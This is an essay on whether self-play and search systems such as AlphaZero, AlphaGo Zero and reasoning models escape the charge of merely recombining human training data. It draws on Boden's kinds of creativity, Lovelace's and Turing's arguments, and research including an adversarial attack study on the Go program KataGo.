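# Whether self-play, search and environment interaction escape the charge of recombining training data

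## The recombination charge and the systems that generate their own data

Generative models learn to produce text, images, code or other material from large collections of examples, most of them made by people. The recombination charge is the common criticism that such a model only rearranges its training data, so its outputs are not original. Critics usually direct this charge at language models and image generators, which learn from human writing and pictures.

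Researchers have also built systems that generate much of their own data. Some programs learn chess by playing against themselves, some language models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, and some search programs keep the best of many machine-written candidates and vary them again. It's not obvious that a complaint about recombining human data applies to a system that received little of it or went on to learn from its own results.

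### What the charge can mean

The best-known related criticism comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), who described a language model in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. They mainly objected that the text lacks meaning because no one's communicative intent lies behind it. Whether the text is original is a separate question, since a chess program means nothing by its moves but can play one that no one has played before. People have since used "stochastic parrot" for both complaints. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the dispute, argues that the critique looks refuted on some interpretations and sound on others because it lacks a clear definition.

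Taken most literally, the recombination charge is that a model's outputs consist of pieces copied from its training data. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) defends a version of this for diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. Drawing on 2024 work by Kamb and Ganguli, the paper describes such a model as breaking its training images into small patches and fitting them together so that neighbours match. That would explain why these models sometimes draw trousers with three legs, since each patch fits the ones next to it but nothing checks the whole image.

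The evidence for text is mixed. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), a paper on intellectual property law, cites studies in which models reproduced training passages word for word, particularly when the prompt contained the right opening words, and others in which models produced new structures that went well beyond memorization. It also points out that one output closely resembling one training example doesn't establish copying, because a system that makes new things will occasionally produce something similar to an existing one.

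More commonly, critics accept that the outputs are new but claim that they stay within the training distribution, the range of things that resemble the training examples. *From Generative AI to Innovative AI* (2025) says that generative models interpolate and recombine existing patterns, and therefore can't deliver groundbreaking theories or wholly new styles. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) replies that training finds a structured surface within the space of all possible outputs, and that a model can move along this surface to places where no training example lies and produce something that is neither a copy nor noise. The reply seems right, but the critics still have a point, because the shape of the surface came from human data.

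Someone could grant that a program produced an unprecedented and excellent result and still credit the achievement to its programmers, or to the people whose work went into the training set. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, treats credit as a philosophical question, distinct from the factual one of what programs can produce, but she rejects the slogan that a computer can do only what its program tells it to do. Harold Cohen, who wrote the drawing program AARON, called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one; he had enabled its colour schemes without being able to dictate them. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) also separates judging an output from attributing creativity to the machine. Evidence about where a system's data came from bears directly on whether the system copies or is confined to its training distribution,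 but only indirectly on who deserves credit, because people also wrote the self-play program.

On any of these readings, the charge must be more than that outputs have older parts. *The Variance Paradox* (2025) follows a long tradition that defines human innovation as recombination, and whose sources include the economist Joseph Schumpeter's "new combinations". If that tradition is right, critics need to explain what makes the machine's combinations poorer than human ones. They may well be able to, because recombination comes in degrees. When AI agents drafted constitutions for *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), most of their ideas combined a familiar human framework, such as privacy or labour rights, with a technical fact about AI, such as that a system's state can be copied. Only a small share of the clauses differed greatly from the human texts.

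### How a language model gets its data

The charge is at its strongest when it rests on how language models work. A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it handles as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks). The probability of a whole passage is a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

During pretraining, engineers run the model over a huge body of text, including much of the web, and adjust its parameters to make the token that came next more probable. To generate text, a program samples a token, which means drawing it at random according to the model's probabilities, then adds it to the passage and repeats. If the model gives "mat" a probability of 40 per cent after "The cat sat on the", about forty in a hundred draws will be "mat".

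A seed model is a pretrained model from which further training or search starts (many papers use the term "base model"). For example, if engineers train a model on web pages and textbooks and then on algebra problems, the seed model is the model as it stood before the algebra training.

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) base their argument in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* on how language models generate text. Everything a language model outputs is a sample from a probabilistic model of human language. An AI agent, which calls tools and acts on the results, runs the same prediction in a loop. Even when an agent writes itself a new tool, the tool's code is another sample from the same model.

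Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that agents' outputs can be valuable, novel and surprising, and they cite a formula in theoretical physics that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 derived. But they class such work as interpolation (looking between the examples) or extrapolation (looking beyond them). They find no "hyperpolation", which would alter or drop the dimensions that define a domain. A new and correct formula therefore doesn't refute this version of the charge. That makes the charge robust but also hard to test, and they concede that the problem of testing for this sort of creativity may have no solution.

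They write that a model follows what it learned from people unless fine-tuning, the further training after pretraining, has pushed it away from that. Systems that generate their own data either push a model away in this way or never start from human examples.

### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning trains a system on the consequences of its own actions. The system has a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability. In noughts and crosses, a policy might open in the centre 60 per cent of the time and in a corner the other 40. When the game ends the system receives a reward, a number that scores the result: 1 for a win, say, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher rewards. If x is a situation, y an action that the policy π produces and R(x, y) the reward, then training tries to increase

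J(π) = E[R(x, y)], with y sampled from π(y | x),

where E stands for the average over many tries. The quantity that training or search tries to increase is the objective. In pretraining, the objective rewards agreement with what a person wrote. Here it needn't refer to human behaviour at all, and that difference is the main reason to think the charge might fail for these systems.

A simulator is a program that stands in for an environment and returns the consequences of an action. For example, a driving simulator takes a turn of the wheel and returns the car's new position, though it only approximates a real road. Simulating chess needs only a program that applies the rules, and the simulation is exact because the rules determine the result of every move.

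In game self-play, a system plays against a copy or version of itself. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, opens with this match. AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with look-ahead search, started from random play and learned only from games against itself.

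Language models more often learn against a verifier, a program that checks or scores an output. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list. A unit test, which is a simple verifier, gives the function the list 3, 1, 2 and accepts only 1, 2, 3. The seed model samples eight attempts, and two pass. Training makes the token choices in those two attempts more probable and the choices in the other six less probable, then moves on to the next problem. Language models that have had a lot of this training and write out long chains of steps before they answer are called reasoning models. The eight attempts are new data that no person wrote, but the seed model that produced them learned to program from human code.

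Researchers also use the term "self-play" for language models, usually when a version of the model sets tasks for itself. In *KnowRL* (2025), the model generates both the inputs and the rewards, and the reward measures how well the model's judgements agree with one another, without comparing them to a reference answer. This is very different from chess, where the rules determine who won regardless of what the players think.

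Evolutionary search varies candidates, scores them and keeps the better ones to vary again. Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell* describes older evolutionary art programs that made random changes to their own rules, while a person picked the most pleasing images in each generation. In recent systems, a language model proposes the changes and a program selects the best results. For example, to find a faster sorting routine, the system gives the model two of the best routines so far, asks for an improved one, times it on test lists and stores it if it is correct and fast. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) names FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as leading examples of such systems. The language model need not change during the search, because progress can accumulate in the stored candidates.

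| Set-up | Where the data come from | What human material remains | What supplies the objective | What checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game self-play (AlphaZero) | Games the system plays against itself | The rules of the game and the design of the learning program; no human games | The winning condition in the rules | The program that applies the rules |
| Reinforcement learning against a verifier (reasoning models) | Answers the model samples to a stock of problems | The human text behind the seed model, usually the problems, and the choice of verifier | A reward for passing the verifier | A proof checker, a unit test or a comparison with a known answer |
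| Evolutionary search with a language model (AlphaEvolve) | Candidates the model proposes as variations on earlier ones | The human text behind the seed model, the task description and the scoring function | The scoring function | A program that runs each candidate and scores it |

AlphaZero is the clearest counterexample to the literal charge of copying, because it trained without human games. People still wrote the rules, which determine the legal moves and what counts as winning. A reasoning model depends on people both for the text it starts from and for the choice of verifier that checks its answers. Evidence from AlphaZero therefore doesn't transfer to reasoning models without further argument, though commentary on AI often treats the two together.

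### Kinds of newness

Franceschelli and Musolesi take their standard of originality from Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist whose categories appear in most of this literature. For Boden, a creative idea has to be new, surprising and of some value, and she distinguishes three ways of arriving at one.

Combinational creativity makes unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds things nobody had noticed within a "conceptual space", a structured style of thought with its own rules. Chess, one of Margaret Boden's examples of such a space, has a finite number of possible moves, but far too many for anyone to have tried them all. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, so that previously unthinkable ideas become possible. Her example in *Computer Models of Creativity* is benzene.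 Chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, and Friedrich von Kekulé had to give up that assumption to propose a ring.

Boden admits that exploring a conceptual space shades into transforming it, because any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that wasn't possible before. Somebody has to judge whether a given change is fundamental. For self-play, that judgment depends on how the space is defined. AlphaZero can't alter the rules of chess, so if those rules define the space, everything it finds is exploration. If the space is instead the way strong human players think about chess, a program that plays well while breaking their principles might count as transforming it. Boden describes conceptual spaces as styles of thought that a social group shares, which gives some support to the second definition.

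In 2009 she thought combinational creativity was the hardest of the three for computers, because no program had anything like an adult's store of associations. Pretraining on human text has since supplied a very large store, and critics now complain that combination is all these models can manage. Wang and colleagues gave language models two kinds of programming task, one that requires fusing ideas from different domains and one that forbids the obvious method. They scored each solution by multiplying its correctness by its distance from comparison solutions. Larger models did much better on the first kind of task but showed limited gains on the second. This is consistent with the critics' view, but the comparison solutions were not the models' training data, so the scores don't measure how much a model had seen before.

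Boden also separates ideas that are new to their producer (P-creative, for "psychological") from ideas that are new in history (H-creative). She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but it is still new to her. It is often hard to establish that an idea is new to a pretrained language model, because the idea may be somewhere in a training set too large to inspect by eye. This is easy to establish for AlphaZero because it trained on no human games, so a standard opening it arrives at is new to the program even if humans have long known it. Showing that a result is also new in history requires comparing it with the human record.

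### What remains fixed

Critics who accept all this can still point to three limits on a system that generates its own data. The first is the objective. Franceschelli and Musolesi note that self-improving agents work only on tasks where a computer can validate the result, and that this validation alone guides their improvement. The second is the simulator, because a system that learns inside one encounters only the consequences that the simulator's makers programmed. This is harmless in chess but much less so for a car or a molecule. The third is the seed model, where there is one. The algorithm in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) needs no further training data, but it requires a pretrained model and a reward function. *Search Self-play* (2025) says that earlier methods, in which a model both sets and solves its own problems, are limited by the model's internal knowledge.

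## The case that self-play escapes the charge

These limits don't show that a system learning from its own games recombines anything people made. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, have argued especially strongly that such systems draw on data no human wrote.

### Experience as data

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) uses "experience" to mean the data an agent generates by acting in an environment and observing what happens. Silver and Sutton accept that imitating human text has made language models competent at a wide range of tasks. But they doubt that imitation alone will take a system past human ability in the most important fields, because the human record doesn't contain new theorems or technologies.

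Experience also changes as the learner improves. A chess program that knows only the rules will lose its queen carelessly in most of its early games, and those games teach it to defend its queen. Its next games contain subtler mistakes, which are the ones it now needs to learn from. Silver and Sutton argue that a strong learner soon outgrows any fixed procedure for generating examples.

Their example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language a computer can check. It started with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with the proof checker. The human proofs may have shaped the later ones, so the thousand-to-one ratio is only weak evidence that AlphaProof did more than recombine them. AlphaZero is better evidence because it started with no human examples.

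Silver and Sutton make a similar argument about rewards. Developers often train language models on the approval of human raters, who judge an answer without seeing what would happen if someone acted on it. A system trained this way can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. A "grounded" reward measures consequences instead. A person can still supply one, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tasted rather than judging the recipe. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, applies the point to AlphaGo's most famous move, which expert commentators thought was a mistake. Human raters might have rated it poorly, and training would then have made such moves rarer.

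Silver and Sutton warn that an agent without this contact with the world becomes an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. Silver also gives the example of a language model trained in a world where everyone believes the Earth is flat. Pretraining would reinforce that belief, but an agent that could run experiments might find the error.

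The example is a little too simple. The writings of flat-Earth believers could include sailors' logs and eclipse records, and a model that reasoned well might notice that these don't fit the theory. But it would have trouble establishing whether the theory or the records were wrong without making its own observations, so a weaker version of Silver's point still holds.

Silver has since founded a company on this view. In a podcast that DeepMind released in April 2025, he said that AI systems would have to "discover new things that humans don't know". In January 2026, Kahn revealed Silver's departure from DeepMind and reported that he was launching Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up in London. According to an unnamed person familiar with Silver's thinking, the company aims to build a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Sequoia Capital, an investor in the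 company, describes a learner that uses no pretraining or imitation. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. The funding reflects investors' confidence, but the evidence for Silver's view still comes mostly from games.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier self-play agents never moved from closed problems with one exactly defined reward to the open-ended problems of the real world. Sutton is also sceptical of simulators, and Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his view that the world is massively more complex than any of them. This worry doesn't arise in a board game, so the case that self-play escapes the charge is easiest to examine in games.

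### The learning loop in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go without human games. AlphaZero followed within months and applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Each starts with a neural network whose parameters, written θ, are random. Given a board position s, the network computes

(p, v) = f_θ(s).

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is. A v close to 1 predicts a win. Neither output is useful at the start of training.

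Before each move, the program looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search. Plaat dates the method to 2006 and says it seemed strange to researchers used to programs that tried every move, because it sampled some moves and deliberately skipped others. The search builds a tree of possible continuations. For each move a from a position in the tree, the program stores the network's probability P(a), the number of times N(a) the search has tried the move, and the average value Q(a) of the positions that came after it.

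A single pass through the tree is called a simulation. It starts at the current position and keeps choosing the move with the highest score, where

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N_total / (1 + N(a)).

N_total is the number of visits so far to all moves from that position, and c sets how widely the search explores. Q(a) favours moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as N(a) grows.

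When a simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the network estimates its value, v. The program adds v to the averages for every move on the path, flipping the sign at each turn because a good position for one player is bad for the other. If the simulation reaches the end of a game, the program uses the actual result instead. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move in training, and AlphaZero ran 800.

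The share of visits that each move received, π(a) = N(a) / N_total, is the search's verdict on the position. In the opening phase of a training game the program picks its move at random according to these shares, and it also mixes some noise into the network's probabilities so that the search occasionally tries moves it would otherwise ignore. When the game is over the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Every position in the game then becomes a training example consisting of s, π and z. Training changes θ to reduce the loss

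L = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖².

The squared term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. The sum over moves is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that the search visited often. The last term, where k is a small constant, keeps the parameters from growing too large, which discourages memorization. The improved network guides the search in the next batch of games, which are then used to train it again.

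Self-play training can begin from random play because the rules determine the correct result of every finished game. A search that starts a few moves from the end reaches finished games, so it doesn't have to estimate their results. Once the network has learned to judge positions near the end, a search that starts ten moves earlier can rely on those judgements. The network learns to judge progressively earlier positions in this way, and no step compares the program's moves with a person's.

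### One position, worked through

Suppose a player can choose between moves A, B and C, and let c be 1. The numbers are invented, and a real Go position can have hundreds of legal moves. The network gives A a probability of 0.60, perhaps because A captures a stone and captures usually helped in earlier games. A does well in the first few simulations, but deeper ones begin to reveal a strong reply.

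| Move | Network's probability P | Visits after 16 simulations | Average value Q | Bonus | Score | Visits after 400 simulations | Next network's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 24 (6%) | 0.35 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 372 (93%) | 0.60 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 (1%) | 0.05 |

After 16 simulations, B's bonus is 0.30 × √16 / (1 + 5) = 0.20, which gives B a score of 0.40. A's higher probability no longer makes up for its lower average value, so the seventeenth simulation tries B. By the end, A's average has fallen to −0.18 and B's has settled at 0.30, so the program plays B and goes on to win.

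The training target for this position is therefore 6 per cent for A, 93 per cent for B and 1 per cent for C. With the old network's probabilities, the part of the loss that concerns moves is about 1.17. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05, this part falls to about 0.57. (A single example wouldn't move them this far, but thousands of similar positions might.) The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts with B as the most probable move and can use its simulations to look further down that line.

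The search corrected the network by applying the same network to positions further ahead and combining it with the rules. "Rearranging the training data" is therefore an odd description of the process. By this stage the training data were the program's own earlier games, and the search reached a conclusion that contradicted the habit the network had learned from them. This leaves open whether the network's weights then contain information that the rules did not.

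### What the programs found

The most famous example comes from AlphaGo. Its designers first trained a network to predict human moves from about 30 million positions in recorded games, then improved the program through self-play. Its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 shocked professional players. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) reproduces Silver's account of the move, a "shoulder hit", which is a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's. Go players learn from an early age to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played this one on the fifth.

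Silver told Cade Metz of *Wired* after the match that AlphaGo's network, trained on human games, had put the chance of a person playing Move 37 at about one in ten thousand. The search selected it anyway, as in the worked example, but from a much lower starting probability. Move 37 is therefore good evidence that a program can depart from the human examples it learned from. It is weaker evidence against recombination in the broad sense, because the shoulder hit is a standard technique and only its use on that line at that moment was new. Silver calls the move creative, but the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the philosopher Sean Kelly disagree.

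The probability by itself is also weaker evidence than people often assume. In the fourth game, Lee Sedol won after playing a move, the 78th, to which AlphaGo's network had given similar odds. A move that is improbable under a model of typical human play may be brilliant or a blunder, and only the rest of the game can show which.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which removes the complication of human training games by learning without them. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a stronger version that had used human data and had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

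The same paper compares AlphaGo Zero with a player built on a network of the same design that was trained to predict human experts' moves. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, yet AlphaGo Zero defeated the player within the first 24 hours of self-play training. If skill at Go were a matter of reproducing the patterns of expert play, the better predictor should have won.

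AlphaZero's chess results are similar. It trained on 44 million games in nine hours, using thousands of specialized processors, then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), Silver described a game in which AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row and offered a fifth. Stockfish, which then evaluated positions based on human judgements, calculated that it was winning easily. AlphaZero's evaluation favoured the position over the pawns, and Silver called this way of understanding the game "unthinkable according to the norms of chess".

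A program could win all these games by playing familiar moves more accurately, so strength doesn't establish novelty. Better evidence is what AlphaGo Zero did with joseki, the standard corner sequences that Go players have refined over many centuries. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Silver says that over the 40 days of training the program found the joseki that humans play. It later dropped some of them in favour of sequences that humans didn't know. The 2017 paper gives a timeline for only five of the human joseki, so Silver's broader statement that the program found all of them rests on his recollection.

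The human joseki were new to the program in Boden's sense, and their reappearance suggests that good corner play depends on the game itself and that anyone who plays enough will find it. The later sequences were also new in history, as far as Go players could tell. AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. Beginners meet ladders, which are zigzag chases across the board, in their first lessons, but the program grasped them only late in training.

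Such cases also occur outside board games. The poker program Libratus, which worked out its strategy by playing against itself, beat leading professionals in 2017. It sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. Good players had long associated such "overbets" with bad players, but as Libratus's co-creator Noam Brown recalls in *AI Finds A Way*, they adopted the idea after the match and now use it in high-stakes games. Dharna and colleagues also describe M-FOS, a small-scale experiment in which learning agents played the same simple game against each other many times. The agents arrived at a form of extortion that game theorists had identified only within the previous fifteen years or so, and if the experiment had come a little earlier, the agents would have found it first.

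### What people learned from them

If self-play programs find things that people didn't know, people ought to be able to learn from them. This is a useful test, because a program that only rearranged human knowledge would have less to teach the best players.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero's internal activity, the numbers that pass between the network's layers as it evaluates a chess position. They took positions where the search had rated one continuation well above another and looked for a direction in those numbers that consistently separated the better continuation from the worse. Each such direction was a candidate concept, something like "this kind of plan is good here", though most had no name in chess literature.

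Most candidate concepts were useless for teaching, so the team filtered them. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet have it and trained that version on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept only if the earlier version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. To test for novelty, they compared AlphaZero's internal activity on its own games with its activity on games between strong humans. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than the patterns from human games did.

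Four top grandmasters then worked through puzzles built on the surviving concepts. They first solved some unaided, then studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and finally attempted new puzzles that used the same concepts. All four matched AlphaZero's moves more often on the final puzzles than on the first ones. The result is encouraging, but there were only four participants and no control group, so practice with this style of puzzle could account for some of the gain. The study also measured agreement with AlphaZero, which shows that the players learned something but not that it would win them more games.

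Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. It used a modern Go program to estimate how much each move changed the chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have played, which took 58 billion simulated game patterns. It also recorded when each game first departed from every earlier sequence in the data.

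The quality of professional Go play changed little for decades, then rose noticeably after AlphaGo's victories. Novel moves also became more common and better, with novelty more closely associated with good play after 2016 than before. A program judged the moves, so players who imitated programs would score higher almost automatically. But these programs are far stronger than any human, and their evaluations are about the best measure of move quality that exists. Some players surely memorized the programs' moves, but this hardly matters for the recombination charge, because moves that professionals had to copy from a machine were not already in the professional record.

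The study can't separate AlphaGo's influence from that of the many later programs, some of which players could run at home. It also doesn't isolate systems trained purely by self-play, since the first AlphaGo had learned from human games. It does show that ideas in Go, which used to pass only from people to programs, now also pass from programs to people.

### Marcus on built-in knowledge

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about deep learning, objected to DeepMind's description of AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate, without human knowledge. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he pointed out that its designers had given it the rules of Go and a tree search procedure that it didn't learn from data. They had also chosen a type of network suited to a grid where the same local pattern can occur anywhere. He also noted that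 they made eight training examples out of one by rotating and reflecting the board, which doesn't change the meaning of a Go position.

AlphaGo Zero's strength depends heavily on search. Its final version had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Its network playing alone, without looking ahead, was rated 3,055, slightly below the first version of AlphaGo, which beat the European champion in 2015. Plaat calls AlphaGo's methods the culmination of decades of work by many researchers, so AlphaGo Zero owes much to human ingenuity even though it learned without human games.

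DeepMind's later systems address part of this. AlphaZero dropped the rotations and reflections, which don't work in chess because pawns move in only one direction, and it still surpassed AlphaGo Zero. Kahn notes that a successor, MuZero, mastered several games without being told their rules. It learned its own model of how a game unfolds and searched within that model. But MuZero still used tree search, and during training the real game's rules still determined which moves were legal and who had won.

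But I don't think this kind of built-in knowledge revives the recombination charge. Tree search is a general method for looking ahead, and symmetry is a fact about the board. Neither these nor the rules of Go determine whether to play a shoulder hit on the fifth line. A person who learns Go alone from a rulebook also starts with a brain shaped by evolution and a habit of thinking ahead, and nobody would call her openings rearrangements of the rulebook. Marcus mainly argued that intelligence needs innate structure. AlphaZero supports that claim, which is different from the claim that its moves came from people.

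A related weakness is that little learning carries over between games. AlphaZero needed separate training for chess, shogi and Go. Silver conceded in the interview with MIT Technology Review that if someone changes the rules, a human player doesn't need another 2,000 years to work out how to play.

### Positions that self-play missed

A more troubling result appears in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues. They trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, a freely available Go program that learned largely as AlphaZero did and plays far better than any human. Their program could play any number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its training used less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

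The attacking program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it plays Go badly enough that ordinary amateurs can beat it. Its most effective strategy is to let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save. A decent human player would normally see the danger. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned this strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play.

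Such a weakness can survive self-play because both sides use the same network. If the network misjudges encircled rings, neither side aims for one, and neither loses because of the mistake. Games that would expose the error are therefore rare, and the network's estimates in those positions are extrapolated from different ones. KataGo thus has its own training distribution and can fail badly outside it. Silver and Sutton say that experience grows with the learner, but the new experience comes mostly from positions the learner already tends to reach.

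Efforts to fix this weakness have had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first, already adopted by KataGo's developers, added positions from the attack to its training. This stopped the original attacker, but a newly trained one won 91 per cent of games. The second alternated between training attackers and training KataGo to resist them, over several rounds, but a new attacker still won 81 per cent of games. The third replaced the usual type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the older design was to blame. The attacker won 78 per cent of games against it.

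Defenders of self-play can reply that a gap in the data doesn't show that the data came from humans. KataGo's blind spot is, if anything, evidence that the program didn't absorb human Go, since people who learn the game in the usual way notice when a group is in trouble. The program that attacked KataGo also learned by trial and error, and it found a winning strategy that professionals had not thought to try against these machines. So one system's self-generated data exposed a gap in another's. But the researchers had to change the opponent to find that gap, because more games between identical copies would probably have kept missing it.

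## The case that the machine only draws out what was specified

A critic can accept that AlphaZero didn't learn its moves from human games and still deny that it originated them. People chose the game and set the program to win it. On this view, those choices already determined which moves were good, and the program only found them. This objection is older than electronic computers and doesn't depend on training data, so evidence that a system learned without human examples doesn't refute it.

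### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation of a French account of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, and added long notes of her own. The last, Note G, shows how the machine could calculate a sequence called the Bernoulli numbers, and warns against exaggerating the machine's powers. The Engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She saw its role as helping people make available what they already knew.

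Lovelace thought highly of the machine. In an earlier note she suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between notes in a form it could work on. Her claim was about where the results came from, and it isn't limited to Victorian hardware. Bozenhard's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Criss-Crossing Creativity*, points out that Babbage's design was general-purpose, so with enough memory and speed it could run any program a modern computer can.

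Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation. He restated her remark as the claim that a machine can never do anything really new, and then as the claim that it can never take people by surprise. He answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated hastily and the machine's result differed from his own.

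He also gave a better reason, which is that working out the consequences of a fact takes effort and can teach people a great deal. He thought people who share Lovelace's view tend to assume, wrongly, that a mind that knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Someone who has learned long multiplication doesn't know the product of every pair of six-digit numbers, and someone who has read the rules of Go doesn't know how to play it well.

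Near the end of the paper, Turing described machines that would learn as children do, and he expected their teachers to be largely ignorant of what went on inside them. This answers Lovelace more directly, because an order to learn doesn't specify what the machine will do once it has learned. Bozenhard makes the same reply about modern systems. He argues that Lovelace's remark fits programs whose programmers had to write every rule, but that programmers of learning systems often don't know what rules their systems follow.

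That reply is sound, but a critic can still object that although programmers may not know the rules a network has learned, they do know how to order it to learn them. Bozenhard also considers critics who point to a machine's dependence on people for its data and electricity. He answers that human artists depend on others too, since Jimi Hendrix needed a guitar and Picasso studied Velázquez before he transformed painting. The comparison shows that dependence alone doesn't rule out creativity, but not that a network uses earlier paintings as Picasso did. AlphaZero doesn't need that defence, because it had no human games to learn from.

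### Surprise, explanation and originality

Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, objects that Lovelace never mentioned surprise. A rainbow can surprise someone although nobody originated it, so surprise isn't sufficient for originality. It isn't necessary either, because a friend may come up with an original theorem without surprising anyone who knows her. Turing continued to treat surprise as a sign of originality in a 1951 BBC talk. He said that if a program did something interesting that its makers hadn't anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine "had originated something".

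Delacroix distinguishes trivial surprises, such as a sum that comes out differently from a hurried estimate, from those that make people revise their understanding. She accepts that Move 37 made Go experts revise theirs, and so calls it "generative". But she denies that AlphaGo originated anything. The rules already allowed the move, and the experts could have dismissed it as another unfamiliar option. Instead, they recognised that it contradicted their strategic assumptions, so in her view the originality was theirs.

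She argues that to originate something, one must try to interpret what other people expect and depart from it in a way they can still follow. In her view, AlphaGo had only "operational autonomy", like a pupil who can do long division without help. She adds that a toddler's spontaneous dance may be original, but the toddler hasn't originated anything unless some practice grows out of it.

Moves by Go programs meet the requirement about the future, since professionals began to play differently after 2016. Delacroix's case therefore rests on the missing effort of interpretation, and Turing had already replied to this kind of argument. He expected critics to credit a machine's surprises to a creative act by the person surprised, and he answered that people need the same act when the surprise comes from a book or another person. Go experts also had to work out why Lee Sedol's Move 78 was so good,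 and nobody concludes that they originated it. Lee was in trouble and needed a move that worked, so it's also doubtful that he was reinterpreting the culture of Go at that moment.

Delacroix borrows Lovelace's phrase and says that AlphaGo makes available what people are already acquainted with. But people can know the rules of a game without knowing how strong a particular move is. Experts knew the rules of Go thoroughly, yet none of them knew how strong a shoulder hit on the fifth line would be in the position where AlphaGo played it.

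Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a different criterion in 2001, the Lovelace Test. To pass, a program must produce an output by a process it can repeat, which rules out a lucky hardware fault. Its designers must also be unable to explain how it produced the output, even though they know its structure, stored knowledge and basic functions. Delacroix cites their paper as another example of judging originality by what observers know.

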